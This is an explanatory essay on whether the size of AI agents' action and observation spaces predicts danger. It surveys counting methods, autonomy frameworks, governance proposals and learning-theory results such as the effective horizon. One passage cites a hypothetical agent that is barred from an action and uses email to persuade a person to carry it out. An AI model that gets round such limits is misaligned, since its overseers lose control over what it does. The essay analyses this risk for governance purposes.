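# Action and observation spaces as predictors of when AI agents become dangerous

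## What action and observation spaces are, and why they might forecast danger

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action, and repeats the process with the information that comes back. At each step, its action space is the set of actions it can choose from, and its observation space is the set of inputs it can receive. Both terms are standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, and now appear in official guidance on AI systems that browse the web, write software and make payments.

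These spaces vary enormously in size. A program that plays a simple arcade game has a handful of buttons and a small screen, while a program that operates a computer can click anywhere and type anything. Over roughly a decade, the most prominent AI agents have moved from playing arcade games towards operating computers. This trend suggests that how much an agent can perceive and do might help predict when agents will be able to act on their own and cause serious harm.

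### The loop of observation, action and result

In a simple maze game, an agent uses four buttons (up, down, left and right) to move a player across a grid of 25 squares to an exit. At each step, the game shows the agent which square the player is on (the observation), and the agent presses a button (the action). The game then moves the player, or leaves it in place if a wall is in the way, and shows the new square. The action space has four members and the observation space has 25.

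A policy is the rule, learned or programmed, by which an agent picks an action from what it has observed. In the maze, a policy can be a table that lists which button to press in each square. There are 4^25 such tables, about a thousand trillion, even for a game this simple. A learning agent looks for a good policy using reward, a number the game returns to show how well the agent is doing, such as 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. One attempt is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the episode length, T. If the game stops after ten steps, the agent can press 4^10 different sequences of buttons, a little over a million, and each further step multiplies that number by four.

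If we add a locked door in front of the exit and a switch in a far corner that opens it, the screen still shows only the player's square, so the agent cannot see whether the door is open. The game's state, meaning its full situation, now includes a fact that is missing from the observation. This is called partial observability. The same observation can now call for different actions, so the agent has to remember whether it has pressed the switch. Most real settings are also partially observable, and usually hide much more from the agent. For example, an office assistant can read the emails in an inbox but cannot see what the senders intend.

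In today's agents, a language model usually chooses the action, which is typically a piece of text that the surrounding software parses and carries out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common kinds of action: calling an external function such as a calendar, sending a request to a web service, clicking at given screen coordinates, messaging a person or another agent, and writing and running a program. The guide ranks running code as the most expressive. Whatever the program prints becomes the next observation, and the loop is the same as in the maze.

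The meaning of "action space" has drifted. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as everything the agent can access, meaning its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. A learning theorist would measure it by the number of choices the agent has. The difference matters for an agent whose only control is a button that sends a bank's payments, because it can change a great deal with almost no choices. "Reach" is a better word for what an agent's actions can change in the world, which leaves "action space" to mean the set of choices.

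### The capability claim and the reach claim

The forecast contains two separate claims, and people who find it plausible often have only one of them in mind.

According to the capability claim, larger spaces are harder to learn and to search, so an agent that masters one must be good at learning or planning. The real world offers a larger space than any game, so agents get closer to acting in it without help each time they can handle a larger space. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) state the premise about difficulty in a footnote to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*: the complexity of the states and actions "fundamentally determines the difficulty of the learning problem".

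The reach claim is that an agent with more available actions can do more harm, whatever its level of skill. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study of 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents, Stein (2026) argues that tools that open up a large action space amplify risk, but that "a large action space does not itself constitute harm".

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, fits the capability claim but does not support the reach claim. It mastered a game that can unfold in more ways than there are atoms in the universe. But it could only place stones on a board, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it near the bottom of their scale of real-world impact.

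An agent can become more dangerous without becoming more skilled. If a mediocre office agent that can read records is also given permission to delete them, the worst harm it can do immediately becomes much greater. Stein points to agents in commercial use that have deleted live databases by mistake.

The core of the reach claim is sound. If a developer adds an action to an agent and removes none, the set of outcomes the agent could bring about cannot shrink. But this only ranks two agents when one has every action the other has, plus more. It cannot rank a chatbot against a driverless car, because their actions do not overlap. Counting each agent's actions allows a comparison but loses the logical guarantee, because a thousand trivial actions can matter less than one irreversible one.

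The two claims also interact. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, pointed out that an agent barred from some action might use its permitted email access to persuade a person to take the action instead. The more persuasive the agent is, the more it can do with an email account. An agent's reach therefore depends partly on its skill, and a list of permitted actions increasingly understates that reach as agents improve.

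Observation spaces deserve more attention than they get in these arguments. Counting the actions available to an agent misses two risks that come from what it reads. An agent that can read more can leak more secrets, and one that reads the open web will encounter text written to hijack it.

### What "dangerous" means and what a predictor has to do

For this forecast, an agent is dangerous if it can cause severe harm while acting with little supervision. The harm may come from human misuse, a mistake, or goals that the agent's makers did not intend. Skill alone does not make an agent dangerous in this sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even superhuman performance on cognitive tasks does not establish existential danger, and that a system of modest ability can become highly consequential if it is deployed widely or in a critical role.

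A useful predictor of danger has to be measurable before the harm occurs, rank systems roughly by how dangerous they are, and add information that simpler measures lack, such as the amount of computation used in training or a score on a standard test. Counting an agent's possible actions would be unnecessary if action spaces and training computation always grew together.

Measurability is one advantage of using action spaces to predict danger. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, observes that people design an agent's action space, so they know it during development, whereas the states of an open-ended environment are hard even to define, let alone observe. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings, so the measurement has to be repeated for each deployment. And even a complete list of actions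 gives little information about what an agent can do when one of them is "run any program".

Board games offer an encouraging precedent for using size to predict order. Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) surveyed which games computers had solved, to find out what makes a game hard. *Games solved* (Hsu, 2013), a set of lecture slides on that survey, lists each game's number of legal positions and the size of the search tree needed to settle who wins. Chess has the smallest tree of the four games compared here, at about 10^123, followed by Chinese chess at 10^150, shogi (Japanese chess) at 10^226 and Go at 10^360. Programs were stronger at the games with smaller trees. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Around 2007, Chinese chess programs had reached a high professional grade and shogi programs reportedly a low one, while Go programs were still at amateur level.

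The same slides show how easy it is to choose the wrong measure of size. Go-Moku, or five-in-a-row, has about 10^105 positions on a 15-by-15 board, against 10^46 for chess. Yet the computer scientist Victor Allis solved it in 1995, two years before that chess match. Its search tree, at 10^70, is much smaller than that of chess. This fits the conclusion of van den Herik and colleagues that the complexity of the decisions matters more than the number of positions. It is decent evidence for the capability claim within one family of games, though differences in how much effort researchers put into each game could explain some of the pattern. It is not evidence about danger, since all of these programs were harmless.

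Osogami argues against relying on training computation alone. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But much of agents' ability now comes from computation they use while working on a task, which a training threshold doesn't count. It doesn't follow that the size of an action space would capture what the threshold misses.

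### Where the idea appears in accounts of agents

Several groups have proposed criteria for what makes one system more of an agent than another, and most of their lists include some version of the action and observation spaces.

Shavit and colleagues use "agenticness" to mean how far a system can achieve difficult goals in complex environments, adapting to what it encounters and with little human oversight. One of its four components is environmental complexity. A program that plays every board game expertly scores higher on this component than one that plays only chess, and so does a system that can work across several domains, over long periods or with many external tools. This is close to the capability claim, because systems score higher for succeeding in a wider range of environments. The paper also suggests that developers could restrict the action space by blocking some actions entirely,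 requiring a user's approval for others, or making an agent stop periodically until a person reauthorises it. This advice makes sense only if something like the reach claim is true.

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) places systems along five dimensions. One is the sophistication of a system's interaction with its environment, which Bent grades mainly by how flexible the action space is. A factory arm that runs through fixed routines is at the bottom, a delivery robot that picks its actions to suit the circumstances is in the middle, and a household robot that could combine utensils and techniques in new ways to cook a meal is at the top. Systems higher on this scale have more freedom to combine actions, so a robot could move up it without gaining any new movements.

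Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the one nearest to reach. It combines how much an agent can change within its environment, which depends partly on whether its suite of actions is limited or extensive, with how consequential that environment is. A simulation counts least and the physical world most, with influence exerted through human intermediaries in between. Generality is the breadth of tasks an agent can handle. They scored four systems, each from 0 to 5:

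| System | What it can do at each step | Efficacy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Place a stone on a Go board | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Write text | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Write text, call tools, control a browser | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | Steer, accelerate, brake | 4 | 2 |

The scores are two researchers' judgements and the systems are old, but the pattern counts against using the number of actions to predict danger. The car has only a few controls, while a chatbot can write any text, yet the car has the highest efficacy of the four systems because its actions move two tonnes of metal among pedestrians. Of the two language models, the one with more actions does score higher. The reach claim should hold in this kind of comparison, since the model with tools can do everything the plain chatbot can and more.

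An agent's action and observation spaces don't determine how closely anyone supervises it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make separately from an agent's capability and environment. They describe a hypothetical agent at five levels of autonomy, with the same model and tools (web browsing, code execution, document writing and control of a graphical interface) at each. The levels range from one where the user plans the work and the agent helps on request to one where the user only observes. Their other example is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. It has few actions and high autonomy, while an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to consult its user has many actions and low autonomy.

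Singapore's government has adopted much the same distinction. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the country's media and communications regulator, illustrates it with a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Lists file names, and needs approval to read a file | Browses the web and changes files, with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
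| More autonomy | Reads any file freely, but cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses, writes code, tests it and deploys it independently |

In IMDA's scheme, the range of actions affects how bad a failure would be, along with factors such as whether an action can be undone. Autonomy affects how likely a failure is. Treating the action space as a factor in severity seems the most sensible way to include it in a risk assessment. It also means that measuring the action space alone cannot show whether an agent is dangerous in the full sense, because the definition includes "with little supervision" and the developer can change the level of supervision with a setting.

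As of December 2026, no paper appears to both claim that the sizes of agents' action and observation spaces predict when they become dangerous and test that claim against what agents later did. Osogami comes closest. He proposes regulating agents by the length of the action sequences they carry out without a human. He argues that each action may be harmless alone, but "the space of dangerous sequences grows with length". Regulators would permit T consecutive steps only once there was good evidence that all sequences of T−1 steps carry very low risk.

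Osogami offers the scheme as a baseline for discussion, without testing it empirically, and grants that length is not a direct proxy for risk. The evidence the scheme requires would be hard to get. Even the four-button maze has over a million ten-step sequences, so a regulator would have to judge from a tiny sample. The developer also decides what counts as one action, so writing and running a long program might count as a single step. Osogami answers that an agent is not yet fit for deployment if its action space is too open-ended for anyone to check the individual actions. Read strictly, that would rule out any agent that can run whatever code it chooses.

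## How to count an action or observation space

The most basic count is A, the number of actions in the action space. In the four-button maze, A is 4. Large counts are hard to read, so researchers often convert them to bits by taking the base-2 logarithm. One bit is a choice between two options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. Each step in the maze is a 2-bit choice, and a choice among a million options is about 20 bits.

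### Counting actions

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned Atari 2600 games into a standard test for learning programs. The console's joystick has three positions on each of two axes and a button that is either pressed or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions, or 4.2 bits. A Go player can place a stone on one of 361 points or pass, which makes 362 actions, or 8.5 bits. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) uses that count for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi.

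When an agent makes several choices at once, the total number of possible actions is the product of the number of options for each choice, and the total in bits is the sum of the bits for each. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, built an agent for Minecraft, a game of digging and building in a world of blocks. The agent had 20 keys and buttons, each either up or down, and a mouse with 11 possible movements along each axis. That gives 2^20 × 11^2, or about 127 million, combinations (26.9 bits), and the agent picked one of them twenty times a second.

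An agent can avoid the full product by deciding about each control independently. In Minecraft, it then needs 62 probabilities per step (two for each key and 11 for each mouse axis) instead of 127 million. But it can't represent which keys a player tends to press together. Baker and colleagues give the example of a player who walks forward and attacks half the time, and steps left and drops an item the other half. An agent that decides about those four keys independently can only press each one half the time, so it produces one of the player's two combinations one time in eight.

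A continuous control has infinitely many options, since a robot joint, for example, can turn to any angle in its range. Engineers therefore report the number of dimensions, such as seven for an arm with seven independent movements, or divide each dimension into a fixed number of settings. With 256 settings per dimension, the arm has 256^7 possible actions, or 56 bits. With 1,024 settings per dimension, the same arm has 70 bits.

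An agent that chooses among A actions at each step can produce A^T sequences of actions over an episode of T steps, or T × log2(A) bits. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives typical figures of about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns for chess, and about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns for Go. That makes 35^80, or about 10^123, sequences for chess and 250^150, or about 10^360, for Go, which match the search-tree sizes in Hsu's slides.

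The table below applies the per-step counts to a range of agents. The game sizes come from the people who built the agents or their interfaces. For the arm, the click and the typed command, the last steps of the calculation are arithmetic. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Action | Calculation | Options per step | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari joystick | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 | 4.2 |
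| StarCraft II, high-level commands | Fixed list | 44 | 5.5 |
| Go move | 19 × 19 + 1 | 362 | 8.5 |
| Click on a 1920 × 1080 screen | 1920 × 1080 | 2.1 million | 21.0 |
| StarCraft II, point and click | Command and screen positions | About 10^8 | 26.6 |
| Minecraft, mouse and keyboard | 2^20 × 11^2 | 1.3 × 10^8 | 26.9 |
| Seven-dimensional robot arm | 256^7 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 56.0 |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar's interface | Command, units, target and delay | About 10^26 | 86.4 |
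| Command of 20 tokens, vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000^20 | 10^100 | 332.2 |

StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds bases and commands hundreds of units, has three rows in the table. They differ by up to 81 bits, more than the gap between an Atari joystick and the robot arm.

### Counting observations

Observation counts use the same arithmetic and come out far larger. They matter because a policy needs a response to every observation.

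| Observation | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Go board | 361 points, each empty, black or white | 572 |
| 1,000 tokens of text | 1,000 × log2(100,000) | 16,600 |
| Atari frame | 160 × 210 pixels × 7 bits | 235,200 |
| Minecraft frame, as shrunk for the agent | 128 × 128 pixels × 24 bits | 393,000 |
| Camera image | 640 × 480 pixels × 24 bits | 7.4 million |
| Screenshot | 1920 × 1080 pixels × 24 bits | 49.8 million |

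Much of the spread comes from format. If a thousand tokens fill a screen, an agent that reads them from a screenshot receives about 3,000 times as many bits as one that receives the text directly, but little more information. Even a chess position has no agreed size. AlphaZero's input for chess is 119 grids of 64 squares, or 7,616 numbers, while Berner and colleagues put chess at around a thousand values, mostly with six possibilities each. Much of that gap probably comes from whether six yes-or-no entries are counted as six values or one.

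Designers also choose whether an agent receives images or the data behind them. Berner and colleagues built OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, a battle game between two teams of five. They gave it about 16,000 numbers per step, such as the health and position of each visible unit. Human players get most of this information from a screen, and have to click through menus to see some of it. Rendering the images for every training game would have multiplied the amount of computing the project needed.

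### How the description changes the count

The three StarCraft II figures come from three interfaces to the same game. In their paper *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) estimated about 10^8 options for an interface modelled on a human player's pointing and clicking, and noted that the figure depends on the resolution. For example, the command to select units by dragging a rectangle takes two corners and a yes-or-no setting. On a 64 by 64 grid, it has 2 × 4,096 × 4,096, or about 34 million, variants. On a grid twice as fine in each direction, it has 16 times as many.

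*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached StarCraft II's top human league, used an interface with about 10^26 options. Each action specified a type of command, any subset of the agent's units to carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before acting again. The subsets account for much of that number, since 50 units have 2^50 subsets, or about 10^15. By contrast, *Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave its agents 44 commands, such as "Build Pylon" (a type of building), and left out exact mouse and camera control.

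The length of a step is just as arbitrary. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so an agent that acts on every frame can produce 18^60 sequences in one second, about 10^75. Bellemare and colleagues let their agents act on every fifth frame, which leaves 12 decisions a second and about 10^15 sequences. Halving the time step doubles the number of steps, T, and squares the number of sequences.

Counting bits per second instead of per step can reverse a ranking. AlphaStar had 86 bits per step and the Minecraft agent had 27, but AlphaStar acted every 370 milliseconds on average, while the Minecraft agent acted every 50. The Minecraft agent therefore had roughly 540 bits per second, compared with 230 for AlphaStar.

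A macro, one action that stands for several, shortens the episode but lengthens the list of actions. Sending a unit across the map in StarCraft II can take a human player three presses (a key for "move", a key to queue the order, and a click), and Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues bundled them into one action. In Minecraft, collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack presses with the human controls. An agent that pressed or released the attack button at random would succeed about once in 10^18 attempts. Earlier Minecraft researchers avoided this problem by giving their agents an attack macro.

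A shell, the text window through which programmers control a computer, is the extreme case. There are three correct ways to count its actions. Counting the functions available to the agent gives one, "run this text". Counting the possible texts gives 10^100 for commands of 20 tokens, and far more for longer ones. Treating each token as a step gives 100,000 options per step and an episode length of 20 for a 20-token command.

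The last two counts do give the same A^T, because one step with 10^100 options allows the same set of commands as 20 steps with 100,000 options each. Regrouping steps preserves the number of sequences, but changing the time step or replacing buttons with macros usually does not. Regrouping does change when the agent gets feedback. If an agent submits a long program instead of typing one command at a time, it can't read each result and change course, so it has to anticipate what might go wrong.

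### Nominal and effective size

All the figures so far are nominal sizes, meaning the number of actions or observations that an interface permits. Nominal size is easy to look up in Gym, a widely used toolkit of practice problems for learning agents, because each problem lists the allowed actions and the range of every observed number. *Behavior Cloning in OpenAI using Case Based Reasoning* (Peters, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) describes Gym's Cart Pole problem, in which the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. The agent observes four numbers, two of which have no upper or lower limit. This beginner's exercise therefore has a 1-bit action space and a nominally infinite observation space.

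The effective size of an action or observation space is the number of actions or observations the agent has to tell apart and search through in practice. It is usually much smaller than the total number possible, for several reasons.

Some actions have no effect. In the Atari game Beam Rider, pushing the joystick down does nothing, and neither does pressing the button while a shot is already in flight. One of Bellemare and colleagues' planning programs tests for this by trying every action from the current state, comparing the resulting states of the console, and keeping only one action from each group that leads to the same state. Empowerment, a measure of an agent's influence, also counts distinguishable results instead of actions.

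Other actions duplicate or cancel each other. A Minecraft player who presses forward and back together stays put. Baker and colleagues cut 127 million actions to 523,000 by removing such combinations. They then made mouse movement a separate decision. This left 8,641 key combinations (the paper prints 8,461, but its formula gives 8,641) and, when the agent chose to move the mouse, a choice among 121 movements.

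Many actions are unavailable at a given moment. OpenAI Five's interface nominally permitted 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations of action type, timing, target unit and target position. Berner and colleagues counted the actions actually available during two games against the world champions and found averages of 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the character. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that hiding unavailable actions was crucial for learning one of StarCraft II's training exercises.

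Chess and Go show why the distinction between nominal size and legal moves matters for prediction. AlphaZero's nominal action space for chess is 64 squares times 73 ways of moving a piece, or 4,672 options, compared with 362 for Go. But chess has far fewer legal moves per turn, about 35 compared with 250 for Go. Computers mastered chess first, which fits only the ranking by legal moves. The choice of encoding had little effect on AlphaZero. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grid of squares and movements with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

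Similar actions can also form families. *The Natural Language of Actions* (2019) mapped more than 500 StarCraft II action functions to points in space, based on the actions players used around each one. The points formed clusters that matched the game's three factions and common strategies. An agent that learned these families would choose from closer to dozens of options than hundreds, though it would still have to pick an action within a family.

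The effective size of an action space depends on the task, so no general formula gives it. A click on a full screen is nominally a 21-bit choice, but if the screen shows a form with 50 buttons, only about 50 outcomes are possible, which is less than 6 bits. In a drawing program, nearly every pixel may matter. The agent's knowledge matters too. A language model assigns non-negligible probability to only a tiny fraction of the 10^100 possible commands, so its effective choice is far narrower than 332 bits.

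The gap is even wider for observations. An Atari frame has 235,200 bits, but the console has only 1,024 bits of working memory. Apart from a few hardware registers, everything that varies during a game has to fit in that memory, so most of the screen is redundant or decorative. *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States* (2019) describes a StarCraft II input made of 20 grids of 64 by 64 values. Even if each value could only be 0 or 1, there would be about 10^24,660 possible inputs. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, estimates that the game has around 10^1685 possible states, so almost none of those inputs can occur.

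Designers can often discard pixels without losing information the agent needs. Baker and colleagues shrank Minecraft's 640-by-360 frames to 128 by 128, the smallest size at which they could still read the game's menus. But a smaller observation is not always easier to learn from. Bellemare and colleagues gave a learning agent the Atari console's 1,024 bits of memory instead of the screen image, and to their surprise it did no better than agents that used the image. They suggested that the image preserves structure, such as which things are near each other, that is hard to recover from raw memory.

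### Temporal abstraction and the lack of a true description

People usually plan in larger units than they act in. For example, someone can decide to make tea without choosing each muscle contraction. Temporal abstraction means treating a stretch of behaviour as a single choice, and the standard way to formalize it in reinforcement learning is the options framework. An option has three parts: the situations in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each situation. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step. Unlike a simple macro, an option can react to what happens while it runs, and options can call other options. Options suit games like StarCraft II, where planning takes place at several levels at once, as *Learning to Play* notes.

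In the maze with the locked door, adding two options can make the problem trivial or harder, depending on where they lead. Suppose the switch is eight presses from the start and the exit is another six from the switch. There are 4^14 sequences of that length, about 268 million. If a designer adds the options "walk to the switch" and "walk to the exit", A rises from 4 to 6, but the solution is now two choices long, and there are only 36 sequences of two choices. If the designer instead adds options for walking to two useless corners, A also rises to 6, but the solution still takes 14 presses, now among 78 billion sequences.

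Good options contain knowledge about the task, so a small action space can mean that people have already solved part of the task. OpenAI Five reached superhuman play with hand-written rules for buying items and choosing which abilities to improve. Those decisions are part of Dota 2, but the agent's 1.8 million actions don't include them.

A description of an action or observation space can usually be made more detailed, so there is little reason to treat the most detailed one in use as true and the coarser ones as mere conveniences. A key press consists of several finger movements, and a continuous movement can be divided into ever smaller steps. The human interface isn't neutral either, since its designers chose keys and menus to suit human hands and eyes.

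The closest thing to a neutral measure of size is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. By the invariance theorem, switching programming languages changes this length by at most a constant, which is the same for every object. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, argues that using the size of a maze or state space to stand in for difficulty is informal and ad hoc, and proposes looking at the complexity of policies instead. An environment is easy if many simple policies do well in it. Bellemare and colleagues found that in a few Atari games, including Tennis, the one-line policy of refusing to play scored better than anything their agents learned, even though the games have 18 actions and 235,200-bit frames.

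Measuring a policy's complexity is better than counting buttons, but the result still depends on the language used to describe the policy. The constant in the invariance theorem can be larger than the programs being compared. A policy for the maze takes two lines in a language that includes "walk to the switch" and many more in a language of single button presses. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so in practice researchers estimate it with a particular language or compression method.

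Anyone comparing agents therefore has to settle on one interface first. For agents that use computers, a screen, mouse and keyboard are a reasonable choice, because the same controls operate almost all software. The drawback is that every program then gets the same count, so a click is a 21-bit choice whether the window contains a calculator or a company's payroll.

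## What large spaces cost an agent that learns by trial and error

An agent that learns by trial and error usually needs more experience when it has more actions to choose from, but how much more depends on the task. The standard measure of this experience is sample complexity, the number of steps an agent needs before it finds a good policy. If the size of a space predicted sample complexity well, the capability claim would have strong support.

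Most of the relevant experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used agents trained from scratch in games and simulators. This approach is now dated, because today's agents usually start with a great deal of knowledge from a language model. The experiments are still useful because researchers could measure both the size of each task and how much experience an agent needed to learn it.

### The worst case

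Suppose a combination lock has A buttons and opens only after the right sequence of T presses. A wrong attempt gives no hint about which press was wrong. There are A^T sequences, so someone who never repeats one has an even chance of opening the lock after trying half of them. Each attempt takes T presses, so reaching that even chance takes about T × A^T / 2 presses.

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proved that no task is worse than this if the same actions always have the same results, because one learning method has at least an even chance of finding the best policy for any such task within that many steps. They also proved that for every learning method, there is some lock-like task that takes at least that many steps, minus the steps in a single attempt.

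The length of the task matters even more than the number of actions. With four buttons and ten presses, the worst case is about 5 million steps. Doubling the buttons to eight raises it to 5 billion, while keeping four buttons and doubling the presses to 20 raises it to 11 trillion.

Mistakes are easier to recover from in most tasks than in a lock. In the four-button maze, many routes lead to the exit, and a wrong turn adds only a few steps. The worst-case formula depends only on A and T, so it assigns the same difficulty to a maze and a lock that share those values.

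### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues studied random play and found a measure that distinguishes mazes from locks. A player pressing random buttons in the maze is more likely to reach the exit when starting close to it. Of the four buttons, the one after which random play succeeds most often therefore tends to be the right one, so an agent can learn to play well from the results of random play.

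Their algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), does exactly this. It has two settings: k, the number of steps for which it tries every possibility, and m, the number of random trials for each possibility. It works out one action at a time:

1. List all A^k possible sequences of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that begin with those k actions and continue with random actions to the end.
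3. Average the reward over each sequence's m episodes.
4. Keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average.
5. Start each later episode with the actions kept so far, and repeat the procedure for the next step.

GORP has to choose T actions. Choosing each one takes A^k × m episodes of T steps, so the total is T² × A^k × m steps. Writing m as a power of A turns the total into T²A^H, where H = k + log_A(m). The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Roughly, it is how many steps ahead a learner must search exhaustively if it uses random play to evaluate the rest.

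For the lock, only the right first button can lead to an open door, so looking one step ahead is enough in principle. But random play gets the remaining presses right only once in A^(T−1) attempts, so GORP would need about that many trials per button. H is therefore about as large as T, and GORP gives the learner no advantage.

In a task that gives a point for every correct press, H is close to 1 and hardly grows with T. H stays just as low if the points arrive only at the end, because a random player who begins with the right press still scores higher on average than one who doesn't. The lock is hard because a nearly correct sequence earns no more than an entirely wrong one, not because the reward is delayed.

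The worst-case formula greatly overestimates the training needed for Freeway, an Atari game about getting a chicken across a busy road. For the first 50 steps of the game, with three actions to choose from at each step, it gives about 10^25 training steps. Two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, each needed fewer than 1.5 million. PPO shifts its policy towards actions that turned out better than expected, while DQN learns to estimate the reward that follows each action. Both explore largely at random. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated that Freeway's effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million training steps. That bound is more than a hundred times too high, while the worst-case formula is too high by a factor of about 10^19.

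### How well each formula predicted learning

To test these formulas, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a set of computer-generated games called Procgen, and 33 small grid puzzles from MiniGrid. They used a program to list every reachable state in each environment, from tens of states in the smallest to tens of millions in the largest. They then trained PPO and DQN for five million steps in each environment. PPO found the best policy in 95 of them and DQN in 117.

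The table shows how well each formula ranked the environments by how much experience the algorithms needed. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. The correlations cover only the environments that the algorithm solved. S is the number of states.

| Predictor | Correlation with PPO | Correlation with DQN | Typical error for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, T × A^T / 2 | 0.24 | 0.15 | Factor of 7 × 10^10 |
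| States × actions × length, S × A × T | 0.26 | 0.31 | Factor of 20 |
| Effective horizon, T²A^H | 0.81 | 0.74 | Factor of 31 |
| Steps the other algorithm needed | 0.77 | 0.77 | Factor of 2.3 |

The effective horizon ranked the environments about as well as PPO's and DQN's results predicted each other, which is probably close to the best any formula could do. Multiplying the number of states, the number of actions and the length gave roughly the right number of steps but ordered the environments poorly. The guarantee based on that product is for learners that explore systematically, which PPO and DQN don't do.

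The formulas based on size did little better at predicting whether an algorithm would succeed at all. With the best possible cut-off, the worst-case formula was right about PPO in 63% of environments. PPO solved 61% of them, so always guessing "success" would have been nearly as accurate. The effective horizon was right in 86% of environments.

This is strong evidence against using size to rank tasks of similar size, but much weaker evidence about very large spaces. The environments had between 3 and 18 actions, and a correlation measured over such a narrow range can easily understate the effect of size. A command line, by comparison, permits 10^100 commands of 20 tokens. The researchers also limited the length of some episodes, which ran from 10 to 200 steps, to limit the number of states. That would have removed some of the tasks in which size makes learning hardest.

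A more serious drawback for forecasting is that calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of the environment's states, which nobody could write for an office computer. Researchers can run GORP itself instead, as Laidlaw and colleagues did on full-length versions of seven Atari games. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in another three. But running a learner shows how hard a task is to learn only after the learner has tried it, so it is of little use as a forecast.

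### Changing the cost without changing the size

Laidlaw and colleagues also made tasks easier without changing their action spaces or episode lengths. In one experiment, they created 77 versions of the MiniGrid puzzles with extra rewards for progress. The formulas based on size predict no change, because they don't include reward. The effective horizon predicted the change in how much training was needed with a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, which is useful but far from precise. For DQN, an older measure of how far ahead a learner must consider rewards did better, at 0.70.

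The other experiment is more relevant to present-day agents. In 82 environments, the researchers started PPO from a policy that had already learned from human play or from a similar environment. To predict the effect, they recalculated the effective horizon using the pre-trained policy in place of GORP's random play. They report that this accurately predicted how much less experience PPO needed. Neither A^T nor the product of states, actions and length can predict any reduction, since neither depends on the starting policy.

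Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. Random pressing opens a lock with four buttons and a 14-press code about once in 268 million attempts. A policy that picks the right button 90% of the time opens the same lock in about 23% of attempts. A language model supplies this kind of prior knowledge on a much larger scale, so results about agents trained from scratch are a poor guide to how soon an agent built on a language model will master a large space.

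### Randomness and written answers

GORP produces a fixed sequence of actions, so it fails when the same action can have different results. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the idea to such tasks. Their algorithm, SQIRL, still explores at random, but trains a neural network on the results to predict how much reward will follow each action in each state. The network can then estimate this reward for states the agent has never visited.

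The tests used versions of the 155 environments in which the game had a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action. Within five million steps, PPO solved 96 of these, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and the original GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. The number of steps SQIRL needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number PPO needed, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN.

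These results suggest that ordinary learning algorithms succeed in random environments for much the same reason as in deterministic ones. But the 0.83 compares the experience of two algorithms, while the earlier 0.81 compares one algorithm's experience with a number calculated from the task. The researchers also tuned SQIRL separately for each environment, and they present it as a tool for understanding learning, not as a practical competitor to PPO.

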